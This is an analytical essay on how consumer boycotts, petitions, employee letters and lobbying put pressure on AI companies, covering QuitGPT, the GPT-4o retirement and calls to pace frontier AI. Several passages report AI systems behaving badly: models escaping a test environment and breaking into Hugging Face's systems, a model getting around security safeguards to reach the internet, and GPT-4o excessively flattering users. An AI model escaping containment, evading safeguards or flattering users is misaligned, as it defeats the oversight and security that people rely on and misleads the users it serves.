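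Neither crowd size nor an accompanying boycott had a statistically clear effect on the fall, although the estimate for crowd size was imprecise and pointed towards larger falls after bigger protests. Press coverage did have a clear effect, with each extra paragraph in the newspaper associated with a further fall of about a tenth of a percentage point. Protests about labour or consumer issues were associated with falls four to six percentage points larger than other protests. A march about human extinction fits neither category, and companies that had already been in the news a lot had smaller falls, so a famous AI company may be fairly well protected against this kind of damage.

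Petitions are a more direct test of whether token acts can move a company. *Firms' Response to Slacktivism* (2024) studied 1,587 Change.org petitions against Fortune 500 companies from 2012 to 2017. It found that fast-growing petitions with strong social media connections put more pressure on companies to concede, by spreading negative information and threatening their reputations. The effect also depended on the company's visibility and resources. This is good evidence that signatures alone can sometimes achieve something. But a petition with a modest and popular demand will probably both spread faster and be easier to grant, so some of the effect attributed to speed may be due to the demand.

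Sleeping Giants Brasil, a campaign that began in 2020, demanded something that would cost companies little and was easy to check. Its supporters looked for companies' adverts on websites they accused of spreading disinformation, posted screenshots and publicly asked the companies to withdraw them. An advertiser could block one website and reach much the same readers elsewhere, and anyone could reload the page to see whether the advert had gone.

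Conceding was not easy for every company. Banco do Brasil, a state-controlled bank, agreed to remove its adverts from one such site in May 2020. It reversed the decision after a son of President Bolsonaro complained, and then the federal audit court ordered it to suspend advertising of this kind. Luders would have predicted this wavering, because the bank faced anger from both sides.

### How many people quit ChatGPT

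The QuitGPT campaign began in early 2026, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported that more than 17,000 people had said on the campaign's website that they had cancelled or would cancel their subscriptions. If all of them paid $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would lose $340,000 a month.

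On 27 February, OpenAI agreed to supply its systems to the Pentagon for classified work. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had just failed to get the guarantees it wanted against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that within about a week, QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million people had joined its boycott. That total included everyone who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media. Sharing is a token act that doesn't directly cost OpenAI any money, so the total isn't a count of lost customers.

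The total later reached four million. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* quotes the campaign as saying that the figure comes from website signatures, share counts and app usage data. Someone who signed, shared a post and deleted the app might therefore count three times. In an interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers put the number at four and a half million and estimated that they had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations and a $1.5 billion fall in OpenAI's market value. The publisher had not verified these figures. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions are worth $48 million a year, so $1.5 billion is about 31 times a year's lost revenue. OpenAI had no public share price from which to measure a fall, so the organisers presumably extrapolated from the cancellations.

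*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports measurements by the analytics company Sensor Tower. American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. Over the four days to 3 March, they averaged three times the previous month's level. The increase was large, but well short of the almost 600% that the organisers claimed.

Sensor Tower published only percentages, so the number of people who deleted the app is unknown. If 5,000 Americans normally delete it each day, tripling that for four days means 40,000 extra deletions, but if 20,000 do, it means 160,000. Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people who delete it can still use the website.

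Daily use changed much less. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but some of that was probably the usual weekend dip, since the number was only 2% lower than the week before. Worldwide use rose by 3% on the Monday. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* estimated that if OpenAI lost 10 million weekly users, about 1% of the total, and 5% of them had been paying, it would lose about $10 million a month. That is well under 1% of its revenue target of roughly $30 billion for the year.

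### What OpenAI changed in the Pentagon agreement

The direct loss was small, yet OpenAI changed the agreement within three days. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes the original text, which let the Pentagon use OpenAI's systems for "all lawful purposes" and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On Monday 2 March, OpenAI announced additional language stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, explicitly including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services.

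The addition about bought data closed a gap. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that the first version named only private information, which would have left the Pentagon free to use location and browsing records from data brokers. Axios also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had approached the Pentagon to rework the contract, and that they had not yet formally signed the new language. Altman told employees that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

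The timing helps to narrow down the causes. OpenAI announced the change on Monday 2 March, when it could not have known how many subscribers it would lose over the following months. QuitGPT supporters rallied outside its headquarters the next day, so the turnout can't have caused the change, although the campaign had already announced plans for a protest (Euronews, 2026). OpenAI could see the uninstalls and reviews immediately. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose by 775% on the Saturday before the announcement.

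But Altman also spent the weekend answering critics on X, and staff at AI companies were signing letters about military uses, so QuitGPT's share of the pressure can't be separated from the rest. King's view that companies mostly fear for their reputations fits the speed of the change better than a calculation about lost subscriptions does.

OpenAI and the Pentagon also gave up little in this concession. OpenAI kept the contract, and a Pentagon official told Axios that the dispute was "never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the Pentagon had no plans to spy on Americans with OpenAI's systems, it lost nothing by promising not to. The announced change did not include the original clause on autonomous weapons, which requires human control only where the law or Pentagon policy does.

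QuitGPT also wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to political funds backed by technology companies, and its organisers were still demanding this in the later interview. OpenAI moved on one demand and apparently not on the other, though the campaign and the lost customers were the same. This would support Luders's model if ending the donations had the higher concession cost, but that is hard to establish. OpenAI would have lost no revenue, because the money was the Brockmans' own. The concession cost may have been political goodwill or personal conviction, but outsiders can't measure either, and the model explains very little if a hidden concession cost can be inferred after every refusal. A fair test would have to estimate the concession cost of each demand before the company responded.

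### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025 and removed its popular predecessor, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users were furious, and some grieved. The next day Altman said paying users would get GPT-4o back, and it returned within a week. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. About 27% showed some emotional attachment to the model, and 13% showed dependence on it for work or other practical tasks. Users also resented losing the choice of model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

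Restoring GPT-4o cost OpenAI very little because the model already existed. The concession may even have earned money, since OpenAI offered the model only to paying users, which gave everyone else a reason to subscribe. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes a similar earlier case, in which an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users so excessively that many complained, and OpenAI reversed it after a week.

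By early 2026, OpenAI had more reason to retire GPT-4o. Altman had promised in October that a new version of ChatGPT would behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o, so users were less likely to leave over the old model. When OpenAI announced the retirement in January, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because it includes free users, who couldn't. If 5% of users were paying, about 2% of paying users chose it each day. But keeping the model had also become riskier, since families were suing OpenAI over suicides that they blamed on conversations with GPT-4o.

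Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not give way. Some wanted more than to have the model listed as an option. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) includes a category for claims seeking a lasting way to preserve the model or use it independently of OpenAI. Letting users run the model themselves would mean giving away a commercial product. The temporary reprieve OpenAI had granted earlier was a smaller concession than the permanent access it refused.

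Some of the campaign's supporters may well have used GPT-4o to draft their posts defending it, though there seems to be no reliable count of how many. Using AI to write the posts also mattered less here than it would have in a letter to a lawmaker, because OpenAI could see who used GPT-4o every day and who stopped paying when it disappeared.

### Why these customers had influence

OpenAI could give each group something without giving up much, and its customers could switch to other chatbots. The QuitGPT organisers cite the historian Rutger Bregman's remark that the best boycotts are narrow and easy. Their website named alternatives, including Claude and Google's Gemini. On 2 March, Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Anthropic had also recently begun letting users import their stored memories from another chatbot, which made switching easier. As TechRadar pointed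 out, people who had built their work around ChatGPT still gave up more than someone who changes brands of soft drink.

Companies can also count this kind of loss. A subscription business sees cancellations as they happen and can compare them with last week's. After a march outside its office, it has to guess whether the marchers were ever customers and what they will do next.

But a company that counts its losses still has to work out what caused them. ChatGPT was already losing ground to its rivals before OpenAI's Pentagon deal, as *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 5 February. Claude's rise also began before the deal. It ranked 124th among free apps in Apple's American store on 28 January. Sensor Tower's figures put it only a little over 20 places from the top on 22 February, several days before the deal, and it reached first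 place on 28 February. Most of the climb therefore came before the deal, although the last few places are the hardest to gain. The removal of GPT-4o and the arrival of sponsored links in ChatGPT also annoyed people.

None of this explains why uninstalls nearly quadrupled in one day. That jump was almost certainly a reaction to the Pentagon deal. The slow loss of market share mostly had other causes, so a campaign that takes credit for both overstates its effect.

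These cases are well known partly because they produced results, so they also make online pressure look more powerful than it is. A fair sample would include the complaints that AI companies ignored, but most of those leave no record.

### Why a pause costs more

Campaigns to pause frontier AI development face both problems. The concession cost is very high, because a company that stops training new models while its competitors continue will lose customers to them, and probably investors and researchers too. It would also be giving up the product its future depends on.

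The disruption cost is smaller than the QuitGPT case suggests. A customer who leaves ChatGPT for Claude hurts OpenAI but pays another company developing frontier models. Switching pressures a company to behave better than its rivals but does nothing to slow them all down. A boycott for a pause would have to ask people to give up every leading chatbot, or to use only small alternatives whose makers don't train frontier models. Far fewer people would agree to that than to changing apps.

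Stop the AI Race tries to reduce the concession cost by asking each laboratory only for a promise to pause if the others do. In the earlier example, stopping alone for six months cost the company $4.8 billion. Suppose it would lose only $960 million if every rival stopped too, because customers would have nowhere better to go. A boycott would then need 4 million cancellations to outweigh the cost of a joint pause, compared with 20 million for stopping alone.

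The promise itself costs even less. If the company thinks there is a 2% chance that all the others will join, the expected cost of promising is 2% of $960 million, or about $19 million. Even the hypothetical boycott of 200,000 people would cost the company $48 million, so it would be enough to get the promise.

A promise to pause only if competitors do the same is easy to make, but that condition also makes it weak. A chief executive who is sure that competitors will never agree can make the promise just for some good publicity. The first public commitments would therefore be close to token acts. Each new one makes a real pause more likely and the existing promises more expensive to keep. The last company to sign would face the whole $960 million, and it would be under the greatest pressure because it could no longer blame another company for preventing a pause. That pressure might be enough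 to make it sign, or the companies that signed earlier might then look for an excuse to withdraw.

This calculation also assumes that nobody cheats. If the company thinks there is a 25% chance that a rival will secretly continue, and expects to lose the full $4.8 billion in that case, the expected cost of a joint pause doubles to $1.92 billion. Reliable inspection would therefore make the companies more willing to agree, as well as making the agreement work. The companies would also have to decide who must take part, since a pause among American laboratories would not stop a Chinese laboratory.

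A government could solve part of this problem by imposing the same pause on every company in its territory. In the 1990s and early 2000s, large campaigns against American companies did better against highly visible firms when the state or the press supported the campaigns. Pressure on companies and on lawmakers may therefore work best together. A company that has promised to pause if others do will find it awkward to lobby against a law that requires them all to pause.

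### Checking a promise after attention fades

Outsiders cannot check the Pentagon agreement the way users could check whether GPT-4o was back in the menu, or Brazilians could check whether an advert had disappeared. OpenAI published extracts, but critics objected that the full contract remained hidden, according to the San Antonio Observer's *OpenAI Updates Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits Negotiations Looked ‘Sloppy’*. According to The Intercept (2026), the company's muddled messages raised further doubts about what it would do for the government. Lawyers could argue for years over what the word "intentionally" permits, especially if the Pentagon collects Americans' data while looking for something else.

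Verbal concessions suit companies because public attention moves on. In 2017, King suggested that companies might do better to wait boycotts out, since there were so many that none stayed in the news for long. QuitGPT lasted longer, and was still issuing statements when reports emerged that OpenAI was preparing to go public. But The American Bazaar later reported that ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, although its market share had fallen below 50%. With that many users, OpenAI had little reason to fear that the people who left in March would go back and check the contract.

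A promise to pause would be harder to check than either. Companies train new models in private and often release them months later, so a chatbot's users would not notice when a pause began or when a company secretly broke it.

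## Paid developers and volunteer campaigners

The developers who run the training would notice. They also do the work that AI safety campaigns want to slow down, so a few hundred of them could matter more than the same number of marchers. But the theory of weak and strong ties is about why people volunteer, and most developers do their work because a company pays them.

### What a wage does

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked why anybody contributes to a goal whose benefits everyone will share. Suppose a Londoner would value a pause in AI development at $10,000, and her presence at a march raises the chance of a pause by one in a million. Her expected gain from going is one cent, far less than her Saturday afternoon is worth to her. If the pause happens, she will benefit whether or not she marched. If everybody reasons the same way, nobody marches.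 Economists call this the free-rider problem.

Olson argued that large groups overcome free riding with "selective incentives", benefits that only contributors get. American doctors joined their medical association partly for its journal and its help with malpractice claims, and the association could then lobby for all doctors. A wage is about as selective as an incentive can be, because a developer who stops working loses it whether or not she cares about the product.

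Hundreds of people do march, though, and Olson's calculation counts only the benefit to the marcher herself. If she thinks a pause would be worth $100 to each of 8 billion people, and she cares about them as much as about herself, the same one-in-a-million chance is worth $800,000 and she should go. People who worry about human extinction are probably more likely than most to think like this. Seeing friends at the march is also a kind of selective incentive, because people who stay at home miss it.

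But volunteers' concern fades and their friends get busy, while paid developers get a salary every month. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign has 10,000 active volunteers and loses 20% of those who remain each month. Without new recruits, it would have about 2,600 after six months and 690 after a year. A company with 10,000 employees and enough money can stay at that size by replacing everyone who leaves. If the campaign recruits 500 volunteers a month, it will eventually settle at 2,500, when monthly losses also reach 500. It would need 2,000 recruits a month to stay at 10,000. Real volunteers don't leave at a constant rate because the least committed go first, so losses would slow, but the company would still have the steadier workforce.

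Wages solve the free-rider problem only within a company. Competing companies still face it when they consider a pause, because no common employer pays them to cooperate. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, describes this "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" as affecting countries as well as companies.

### One decision, a hundred people

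Managers can also redirect paid staff without changing anyone's mind. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in the months before.

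A movement would have to persuade most of a hundred volunteers one at a time to change what they did every day, whereas Anthropic's managers needed only to agree among themselves to change their developers' work. For a campaign, this is the most hopeful difference between developers and volunteers, because convincing a handful of executives might do more than convincing thousands of members of the public.

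However, those executives are hard to convince, and they are not free to do whatever they believe is right. Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it to improve later ones. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. If a company needs 90 days to build each model with the help of the last one, a 14-day wait lengthens that cycle by 16%, and a 60-day wait lengthens it by two thirds.

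A manager can also undo the decision just as easily, whereas nobody can reassign a volunteer who believes in a cause. If Anthropic's board or investors lose patience, the hundred employees could be back on their old teams within a week.

### Leaving and speaking up

Employees can put pressure on managers. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organisation can leave it ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). Managers listen more to a complaint from someone who could easily leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and few critics remain. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained loudest switched to lorries, and losing them did the railway little harm because it could rely on public money.

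Something similar happened at OpenAI, where some employees left over disagreements about safety and other matters and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, complained publicly that products were taking priority over safety, and then joined Anthropic. OpenAI thus lost some of its best-informed critics to what became a strong competitor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". These departures may therefore have produced a more careful company but also sped up the AI race.

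Staff who stay at an AI company can find that nobody acts on their safety warnings. In late September 2026, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Staff who leave can at least draw attention, as when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic earlier that month started a broad public discussion of AI safety, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026).

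How much a resignation hurts a company depends on who resigns. A hypothetical company that has 5,000 technical employees and hires 100 a month could replace 250 who quit over safety in two and a half months. If those 250 included half of the 40 people who know how to manage its largest training runs, the company might lose a year. Developers also work together and share many contacts, so they have the overlapping ties that help spread actions that require sacrifice, such as resigning. But those ties can spread reassurance as easily as alarm, and a sceptic surrounded by confident colleagues may decide that she is mistaken.

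Developers who dissent can also lose money or, if they are foreign, their right to stay in the country. Much of their pay is in shares, which they may forfeit if they leave early. Until May 2024, OpenAI could cancel shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. It dropped the threat after journalists revealed it. Foreign staff in the United States on the common H-1B visa usually have 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor. These risks don't silence everybody. Christian Ryan of Anthropic mentioned being a foreign national in the comment he added to *Pacing the Frontier*, though his chief executive had signed it too.

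Recruits can use exit before they join a company, by turning down its job offer. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This takes the recruits very little effort, yet it may influence a rival more than a march outside its office, because the rival has lost someone it wanted to hire. Turning down an offer is strong evidence that someone preferred another company, but much weaker evidence of the reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to seem a good fit at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

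All this influence depends on companies needing people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. If the agents could carry on alone, a walkout by the whole staff would stop only a seventh of the work. They can't yet, and the paper describes human attention as the bottleneck. An employee who directs six agents and walks out may therefore halt as much work as seven people do, until somebody else takes over. For now, AI may have increased the influence of experienced staff, while the company hires a smaller share of juniors for its technical jobs. That influence would shrink quickly if agents learned to supervise each other well.

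### When staff pressure worked

In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage in a programme called Project Maven. More than 4,000 of them, about 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

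Assuming everyone who resigned had signed first, about 0.3% of signatories quit. That is about as low as the share of Save Darfur's Facebook members who donated, but Google still gave way. Its managers couldn't know how many of the other 4,000 might follow, and the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, though internal emails suggested it could grow a great deal. The concession didn't last, as Google dropped its pledge on weapons from the principles in February 2025.

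OpenAI's staff had far more success in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He was back within five days of his dismissal, and most of the board left.

Few of the signatories had to do more than sign. Their letter was powerful because OpenAI could not have survived without them, and because Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they had little to lose by leaving. They could have lost more by staying, since a planned sale of employees' shares was in doubt. Some employees later told reporters that they had felt pressured to sign. The outcome was not a victory for safety campaigners, because the staff used their influence to overrule a board that OpenAI had given unusual powers to put its mission ahead of investors.

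The Google employees who protested in April 2024 took bigger risks and won nothing. They occupied offices in New York and California for hours to oppose Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 50 in total, according to the protest group, and kept the contract.

How much employees risked is therefore a poor guide to what their protest achieved. A petition with thousands of signatures succeeded in 2018, while a riskier sit-in failed in 2024. A better guide is how much work the company would lose if the protesters left, compared with what it would lose by giving in. Fifty people were a tiny part of Google's workforce of about 180,000, and Google and Amazon's contract with Israel was worth $1.2 billion. Google had also laid off thousands of people the year before, so its staff had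 less reason to think themselves indispensable. Protesters without scarce skills can still have leverage if there are enough of them. About 20,000 Google employees walked out for part of a day in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and within a week it stopped forcing such complaints into private arbitration. These are only a few cases, though, and they differed in how much outsiders sympathised.

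In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders to insist on the same limits Anthropic was demanding from the Pentagon. The letter warned that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that its competitors would give in. Some signed anonymously, which lowered their risk but made it harder for colleagues to see who agreed with them.

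OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, so the letter failed in its main aim. That aim depended on two rival companies trusting each other, and a petition cannot create that trust. Employees and angry customers may still have contributed to the stronger wording on surveillance that OpenAI added afterwards.

### Signing alongside the boss

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and all of them worked at companies building frontier models. The total passed 1,200 the next day, and on 2 August the software developer Simon Willison noted that it had reached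 1,324.

About 86% of those names were on the letter on the first day, an even faster start than most successful petitions make. But the organisers presumably collected many of them privately before publication, so the letter may have spread slowly from colleague to colleague, as a complex contagion would, and the public count would not show it.

The researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signatories at each company with its number of employees on LinkedIn, in a tally that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He counted 546 of 5,567 employees at Anthropic (9.8%), 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 of 10,219 at Google DeepMind (1.9%). The employee totals include recruiters, lawyers and sales staff who may not have been asked to sign. Mowshowitz adds that a much larger share of the best-known people signed.

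Many of them had little to fear. Amodei signed, so Anthropic employees who did the same were hardly defying him. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within a day. Anthropic's employees signed at the highest rate, which is what we would expect if Amodei's signature made signing feel safe. But Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, so it might have had the highest rate anyway. Even with his support, nine out of ten employees there did not sign.

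The letter's request was also easy to support. It asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It didn't require any company to slow down or any signatory to change what they did at work. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that many of the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want the option of slowing down later, with a neutral body to check that everybody does.

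For most people at Anthropic, then, signing was close to a token act. It probably demanded more of people at Google, whose chief executive was not on the list, and of those who said more than the letter did. When the site listed 1,171 signatories, 76 of them had added comments. Two OpenAI employees, writing under their own names, described their employer's main business as potentially disastrous. Leo Gao wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and Micah Carroll thought that the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

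Nate Soares, who had spoken at the San Francisco march in March, called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or the end of humanity, so readers could assume the first while signatories meant the second. Mowshowitz, who quotes Soares at length, agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate but defends it. He thinks the letter says about as much as it could without losing important signatories. Both can be right, since a blunter letter would have told the public more about what each signatory believed but would probably have had fewer names and no endorsement from OpenAI.

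Even a token signature can be useful among developers. A worried researcher may have assumed that her colleagues were relaxed, and they may have assumed the same about her. After July, she could see hundreds of their names on the statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing, saying that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. A petition among strangers is much less useful in this way, because the people who sign it will never have to decide anything together.

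### What followed the letter

The government has not yet built the tools requested in the letter. On 29 September Donald Trump brought the heads of AI companies to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, but leaves the companies to police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start". He has also welcomed a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither measure would let anyone slow the whole industry down.

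The companies have done more, though still much less than PauseAI wants. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, linked to the letter and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. This could make a promise easier to check, since these evaluators might notice a secret training run that customers could not. In the same month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet (Lotz, 2026, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic followed in November with a delay of at least six weeks, which Amodei said would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which he expects to make up some of the lost time, "but far from all" of it.

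The letter may not have caused any of this. Amodei said he changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to advance much faster by helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He did not cite pressure from staff. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman also cites the break-in, saying that it was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The incident would explain both the letter and the delays. The letter may still have helped by showing each chief executive that senior people at rival companies wanted the same thing.

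Protesters can claim even less of the credit. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down "made little sense" when campaigners proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

A better test of staff influence would be a letter asking one company to stop a particular training run against its chief executive's wishes. If a tenth of the technical staff signed it, managers would have to guess how many signatories meant to leave. Nobody seems to have organised such a letter.

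### Paying for political influence

Companies pay people to influence governments as well as to build models. Industry has had at least 530 meetings with British ministers about AI, while ControlAI has had about one. The comparison is a little unfair, because it compares a whole industry with one small group, and many of the meetings will have been about investment, public contracts or copyright rather than safety. ControlAI has also briefed well over a hundred politicians, most of them backbenchers. But ministers decide whether a backbencher's bill gets time in parliament, and they have heard far more often from companies than from people who want to restrict those companies.

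Company lobbying is also steadier than volunteer campaigning. A company's public affairs team will attend the fourth consultation on a technical standard as reliably as the first, even after newspapers have lost interest. A dull clause in a regulation can matter more than a speech in a debate, but volunteers find it hard to keep attending consultations on such details.

In the United States, companies and their owners also spend money on elections. A super PAC is a fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts to support or oppose candidates, if it doesn't coordinate with them. The super PAC Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman's gifts to a different fund set off the QuitGPT boycott. Meta put about $65 million into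 its own super PACs.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is about a tenth of what Leading the Future and Meta's funds had combined, but it would pay 200 organisers $100,000 each for a year, which is far more than any group that marches for a pause could afford.

Campaigners might reasonably be wary of Anthropic as an ally. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the public should not trust the industry to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it down. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that hold its rivals back. It may also sincerely believe in those rules, and the $20 million has the same effect on an election whatever the motive. The motive would make a difference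 in the details of a law, where Anthropic's paid experts will probably outnumber PauseAI's volunteers.

It is too early to say what the spending achieved. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI are growing. But voters had many other reasons for their choices in November, and super PACs often support candidates who are already likely to win.

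### Salaried campaigners and unpaid developers

Some campaigners are paid too, so the contrast between paid developers and volunteer campaigners is too simple. ControlAI pays the people who lobby parliament for it, and a 2021 donation of cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars gave the Future of Life Institute more money than many start-ups have. Like the companies, these groups have used money to solve part of Olson's problem. They can keep working through a year with little public attention, but they depend on a few donors instead of many supporters.

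Developers don't work only for money, either. Some joined because they wanted to cure diseases, and others because they feared what would happen if less careful people built the technology. Most could earn a very good living elsewhere, so pay explains why they turn up every day better than it explains why they chose this employer. Someone who took the job for moral reasons is more likely to sign a letter, or to leave, if those reasons stop applying. Campaigners who assume that all developers are there only for the money would overlook the people inside the companies who are most likely to help them.

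Many people improve open-source AI software unpaid in their spare time, for pleasure, for reputation or in the hope of a job. Like marchers, they face the free-rider problem, and many lose interest. But no manager can reassign them, and no agreement among chief executives binds them. OpenAI's endorsement of the July letter accordingly mentions working with "the open-source community" as well as with other laboratories. Training a frontier model from scratch takes far more computing power than volunteers can afford, so a pause among the companies would stop most frontier work. But volunteers could keep modifying any model that a company had already released for download.
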